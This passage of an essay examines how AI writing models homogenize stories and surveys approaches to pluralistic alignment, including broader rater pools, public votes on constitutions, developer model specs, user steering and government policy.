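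Simple measures have advantages, though. A beginner may learn more from seven named faults than from being told to develop her taste, and she may be glad that somebody else has picked them out. Nguyen's work on games helps distinguish good uses of such measures from bad ones. A chess player wants very much to win during the game but can stop caring afterwards. A score does less harm if a writer can put it aside in the same way. There is little direct evidence on whether writing scores capture people's values. Heavy chatbot users who said their essays didn't sound like them still recognized the loss, so their original values had not entirely disappeared.

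A third argument is that literary and artistic traditions are owed fair representation. If millions of people write with a few models, a tradition that those models leave out or handle badly becomes harder to continue and easier for outsiders to misunderstand. Charles Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) supports part of this claim by arguing that people can suffer real harm when the society around them reflects back a demeaning picture of them. An Indian writer whose writing tool keeps making Diwali sound like Christmas might have a complaint of this kind.

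Taylor also supplies the best objection. He thinks we owe other cultures a presumption that they have produced something of value, but that we can't owe them a favorable verdict before studying their work. Praise given on demand would be condescending. This suggests that developers owe each tradition judges who know it well, rather than equal scores. Another objection is that traditions, unlike people, have no rights, and a tradition's own members may want to leave it or change it. A model could also represent Nigerian fiction in the right proportion and still write the same village story every time. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, warns that reducing a culture to a fixed definition in a dataset risks stereotyping its members.

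Defenders of a common standard also argue that a shared canon helps people understand one another. Readers who know the same books can refer to them in a word or two, and shared conventions make a stranger's story easier to follow. This is a good reason for people to read some of the same works, but they can do that without new works resembling one another. Generated stories may also be alike without giving readers anything shared to refer to. Two people who have read different generated stories about a lighthouse keeper know the same conventions but have no scene or character in common to discuss.

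Mwesigwa cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's related claim that people from different cultures could not communicate at all if nothing were universal. But the universals Mwesigwa describes are abilities such as forming general concepts and learning from examples, along with some concern for other people. Readers in Lagos and Oslo share these, so they can come to understand each other's stories without first adopting a single standard for writing them.

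## Who could set several standards instead of one

For a model to follow several standards, somebody must decide which ones it learns and when each applies. The company that trains it usually decides, though it can share the decision with raters, the public, users or governments. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for designing AI to serve several sets of values or tastes instead of one.

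### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The three would work quite differently if someone typed only "Write me a story."

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a request. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model couldn't write every reasonable story, but it could offer several openings, perhaps one restrained, one melodramatic and one told like a folktale, and let the person choose. Sorensen and colleagues suggest deciding which answers are reasonable by surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. With a 5 percent minimum, the model would never offer a tradition that only 3 percent of those surveyed enjoy, so the variety it offers depends heavily on whom the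 developers survey.

A steerably pluralistic model follows whatever standard the user names. If the user asks only for "a story," the model falls back on its default. If the user asks for a story like the Onitsha market pamphlets, cheap popular fiction from mid-twentieth-century Nigeria, the model would write one that readers of those pamphlets would recognize. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can flatten the people they describe. Asking for "a Nigerian story," a much broader label, is more likely to produce a stereotype than asking for "an Onitsha pamphlet."

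A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some group of people would. If 60 percent of the group's stories are restrained and 40 percent are melodramas, a thousand requests for a story produce about 600 restrained stories and 400 melodramas. Sorensen and colleagues ask which group a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and note that for many open-ended requests there may be no data on how often people give each answer. Matching also keeps small traditions rare, since a tradition that accounts for one story in a thousand would appear about once in a thousand requests.

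If a thousand people make the same request without details and accept the first story, only the third kind directly changes what they receive. A list of openings helps if people choose different ones, and steering helps if they know what to ask for.

The methods for each kind of pluralism also differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) links steerable pluralism to reward models fitted to particular users or groups, and distributional pluralism to tests based on opinion surveys. It also reports an argument that ordinary training already suits Overton pluralism, because long answers tend to include a few perspectives. The argument is plausible for political questions but much less so for fiction, because a story that switches between three traditions is a different kind of work from a story written in any one of them.

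Combining the work of several models raises the same difficulty. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models trained for different communities contribute answers and another model merges them. The paper's own method trains one small model to give a range of views directly. Either approach could produce a good summary of a debate, but a summary of three stories from different traditions would not belong to any of those traditions.

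The main proposals for bringing in more standards put the decision in different hands.

| Option | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Broader raters | Raters, and whoever recruits them | The preference data, and through it the reward |
| Public votes | Participants, and whoever edits the results | Written principles used in training |
| Developers' documents | The company | Principles, fixed rules and defaults |
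| User choice | Each user | The instructions for one conversation or account |
| Public policy | Governments and funders | Which models and data exist, and what companies disclose |

### Broader groups of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback on language models from 1,500 people, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their background and how they wanted AI to behave, then rated answers without guidelines about what makes an answer good. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile under a pseudonym, so a developer can check whether, for example, older and younger people prefer different answers. This is impossible if a company records only which answer won. However, all the participants spoke English.

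Recruiting more varied raters does little if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

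The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the middle of both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their scores fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contained only 41 percent of the people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

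The survey may overstate the difference between people and models. If the requests were evenly divided between the two scales, each participant's score on a scale came from only about seven choices. Even people who picked among the three prepared answers at random would get averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis also left out every case where someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, which may have removed many choices that agreed with the models. But the finding that all 21 models leaned the same way doesn't depend on the survey of people.

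Zhang, Milli and colleagues explain how a common way of collecting ratings hides disagreement among raters. Companies usually have a model generate up to four answers independently, then ask a rater to choose one. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model gives a religious answer 5 percent of the time, a set of four will include at least one only about 19 percent of the time. The other 81 percent of the time, a rater who wants a religious answer has to choose among secular ones, and the data records only which of those the rater liked best.

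In the researchers' tests, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15 percent of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

The same problem could affect fiction. In the earlier example, a heavily optimized model wrote a melodrama about once in 33,000 stories. A dataset of 233,319 comparisons, with four stories in each, would contain only about 28 melodramas. If developers used that model's stories to collect preferences for its successor, they could recruit raters from every literary tradition and still learn almost nothing about who likes melodrama.

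Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The resulting sets included a traditional answer 60 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 53 percent of the time. Training on such sets helped models learn a preference for either end of either scale, and worked much better than training on independent samples from all 21 models.

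The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and 44 percent of the judgments include a written explanation. The dataset is a good model for a literary version, in which the answers would need to differ in plot and style as well as in values.

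Better data can still be pooled into a single average. Suppose one group prefers restraint by 60 to 40 and an equally large group prefers melodrama by the same margin. The pooled preference is even, so both styles earn the same reward and the optimal model keeps its original mix of the two. If the second group prefers melodrama by only 55 to 45, the pooled preference for restraint is 52.5 percent. At β = 0.02, a model that began evenly split would then write restrained stories more than 99 percent of the time, because strong optimization magnifies a majority.

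The PRISM dataset links ratings to individuals, so developers can use it to fit a separate reward model to each group. Sorensen and colleagues recommend tests that report several scores instead of combining them. A developer could decide to release a new version only if it is at least as good as the old one for every group and better for at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Someone still has to choose the groups, and this rule would not protect people who belong to none of them.

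### Votes on written principles

Members of the public can also help write a model's rules. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down principles and the model uses them to evaluate and revise its own answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic to test a defined process for getting the public's values into training, which the paper says the field lacked. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and reworded them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting constitution. The model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers'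 own constitution.

The experiment showed that the process can work, but the grouping and rewording gave the researchers considerable influence. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A rule that wins a vote may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a more basic objection, that this is a kind of majority rule. If 60 percent of participants voted for "Prefer understated endings" and the principle went into the constitution, the model would apply it to everyone's stories, including those of the other 40 percent. But people can also vote for rules that protect variety. Readers with opposite tastes might all support "Don't assume one style of story unless the user asks for it."

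OpenAI later consulted people outside the United States as well. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. People who agree about how an assistant should behave may still disagree about how a story should end.

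A follow-up from OpenAI examined how participants rated six criteria for a good answer, on a scale from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). These ratings preserve strong disagreements, which averaging would hide, as it did with the contest photographs.

Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated these criteria. A criterion from a little-known storytelling tradition would probably have entered the study this way, so the results couldn't show how many other people shared it. Sending the written criteria back to participants to rate in a second round would help show this.

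### The developers' own documents

Companies have taken advice from consultations of this kind, but they still write the final text. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with explanations of how Claude should act and why. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority over Claude's other training and instructions. The company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and says it will probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions.

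In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. These two instructions would conflict if Claude used professional writers' taste as the standard for every story.

They fit together better if the first is about how professionals behave. A conscientious ghostwriter checks the facts in a client's memoir and tells the client when a chapter drags, but she keeps the client's voice instead of turning every memoir into the book she would have written herself. Following her example would make Claude's work more varied whenever users bring their own material and preferences.

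The example helps less when a user asks only for "a story". A ghostwriter works with a few clients and rarely has to consider how her choices add up across millions of books. Claude could write each person a professional story, yet most of those stories could be about a lighthouse keeper. The instruction about diversity covers this case, but it doesn't specify how much variety is enough or how developers should measure it.

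Much also depends on how Anthropic applies its constitution in training. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers, so Claude's interpretation of it helps shape later models. A ranking usually covers a few answers to one request, but the model would have to compare answers to many requests to notice that stories are too much alike.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the new constitution, on 55 World Values Survey questions chosen because countries differ widely on them. Each question was asked five times. Sonnet's answers were closest to the national averages of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked fourteenth. On 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, Sonnet gave the same answer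 every time, even at a temperature of 1, whereas a distributionally pluralistic model would have varied its answers.

Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt." Sonnet sometimes changed its tone but seldom its position, and none of the 12 countries he tried produced a statistically significant overall shift in the values behind its advice. Where comparison data existed, the advice shifted in 25 percent of cases, and 60 percent of those shifts were toward the average view in the named country.

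He argues that constitutional principles can push a model to extremes, because an instruction to choose the "least discriminatory" answer has no stopping point. As evidence, he reports that Sonnet's answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries on 31 of 47 questions. But he compared a single respondent with national averages. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Sonnet answered 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Many people in that country presumably answered 10 too, so Sonnet's view is common among individuals.

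The study also can't show that the constitution caused the pattern, since Pourdavood didn't compare Sonnet with a version trained without one. He acknowledges that the original training data and human feedback may have contributed. Ignoring a user's country is sometimes the right response, because someone who writes from Egypt hasn't asked for the average Egyptian's opinion. Asking Sonnet to follow a named tradition would have tested steerability better.

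OpenAI's Model Spec relies more openly on users' choices. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the Spec's policies into a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change within safety limits, including tone, depth, format and even point of view. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

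*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review on thezvi's blog, lists "Be Creative" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the defaults that users can change most easily, sometimes just through the context of their request. But an instruction to be creative applies to each answer separately, and a thousand creative stories can still resemble one another. OpenAI also favors detailed policies for their predictability and says they reduce variation across similar prompts, which is useful for safety rules but less desirable in fiction.

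OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their documents in the public domain under a Creative Commons license. A writers' association could therefore adapt either one to its own tradition, but it would still need a developer willing to train a model on the result.

### Leaving the choice to users

Letting users choose a standard requires few resources and accommodates differences between people in the same country or profession. Its main weakness is that most people may never use it. If 1,000 people each request a story and only 50 ask for a particular tradition, the other 950 stories still follow the default standard. The 50 who ask already know what they want, so they probably need the least help finding it.

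Companies could make the default more varied by drawing from several traditions at random or by asking the user a short question before a long piece of writing. Random choice will sometimes produce a story the user dislikes, and questions are annoying when someone wants a quick answer, so a company that measures only immediate satisfaction would probably drop both.

Steering can also produce a superficial imitation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies how well models follow different organizations' decision policies, distinguishes adopting a policy from copying its outputs. In one area it tested, models differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process but were about equally accurate in their final decisions. Similarly, a story could have the names, food and weather of Lagos but the model's usual plot. Developers would have to find and pay readers who know the tradition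 well enough to notice.

Personal settings could also stereotype users. A model that infers a user's tradition from a name or location might give an Indian user stories about arranged marriages whenever she asks for a romance. Letting users choose and change the setting would avoid much of this, and so would offering traditions narrower than a nationality.

### What governments and public bodies can do

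UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions affirms that states may protect cultural variety and support their own cultural work, including with public money. It binds states rather than companies, and the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, voted against it and never joined. An independent expert group advised UNESCO on AI and culture in 2025, but its advice is not binding.

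Some governments have set cultural quotas for broadcasters. France, for example, requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. A quota for generated stories would be much harder to apply, because an official would have to decide which tradition each story belonged to, and a company could meet the quota with stereotypes.

Public money can also pay for models. Singapore supports SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025 with open weights and training data. Such models can serve languages that companies neglect, but covering a language doesn't guarantee variety within it. For example, models repeat character names in four languages.

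Paying for preference data might be a better use of a small budget. Lambert estimates that each human preference costs roughly one to ten dollars, so a collection as large as Community Alignment would cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million. Experienced writers would charge more, but several countries or arts councils could share the cost. They could let any developer use the data, though nothing would oblige the largest companies to use it.

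Standards set by a government can be as narrow as those set by a profession. A ministry might favor the dominant language, prize-winning authors or stories that flatter the government, and its choices would be harder to escape if public schools and libraries all used the same model. Funding several independent panels, with members who change regularly, would reduce this risk. Publishing the panels' disagreements would also show developers where no common standard exists.

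Governments could instead require companies to disclose who rated their data. A useful disclosure would give the number of raters, their countries, languages and professions, how often they agreed, and which models wrote the answers they compared. OpenAI published some of this for HealthBench, but Taylor and colleagues had to piece together who rated the images behind LAION's aesthetic predictor. Companies could protect raters' privacy by publishing group totals instead of individual profiles.

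The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Its preamble encourages developers to follow principles that include cultural diversity, but doesn't require varied output. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code's documentation form covers how a company annotated its data, but that information is for regulators. A company can therefore comply without telling the public whether MFA graduates, crowdworkers or another model judged its stories.

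Disclosure would let researchers check whether models with similar raters produce similar stories. It would also let a school or publisher avoid relying on several models that all learned the same taste. Disclosure alone doesn't change the reward used in training.

### Standards that should not vary

Some standards, such as those for medical advice, should be the same for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers should rule out steering a model toward some outputs, such as hate speech. OpenAI's division between hard rules and defaults is a sensible way to do this, as long as the hard rules stay few and matters of taste remain defaults.

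Deciding how much advice should vary between countries is harder when the advice is moral. One of Pourdavood's prompts came from a father whose son had just come out as gay and whose own parents wanted him to call it wrong. A model that matched the average view in some countries would advise the father to condemn his son, and many people would consider that a serious failure. Pourdavood notes that someone who believes in universal values would see consistent advice across countries as a strength.

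The advice can still take account of local circumstances. If the son could face arrest or violence, the parent needs to know how to keep him safe, which might include knowing whom to tell. Pourdavood similarly distinguishes helping people deal with their situation from endorsing harmful practices.

Fiction needs its own rule, because a writer may want to portray a father who condemns his son and believes he is right to do so. If a developer applied its standard for advice to every character, families in fiction would become kinder and more alike. Readers would lose stories that help them understand people they disagree with, including some written to show the harm such a father does.
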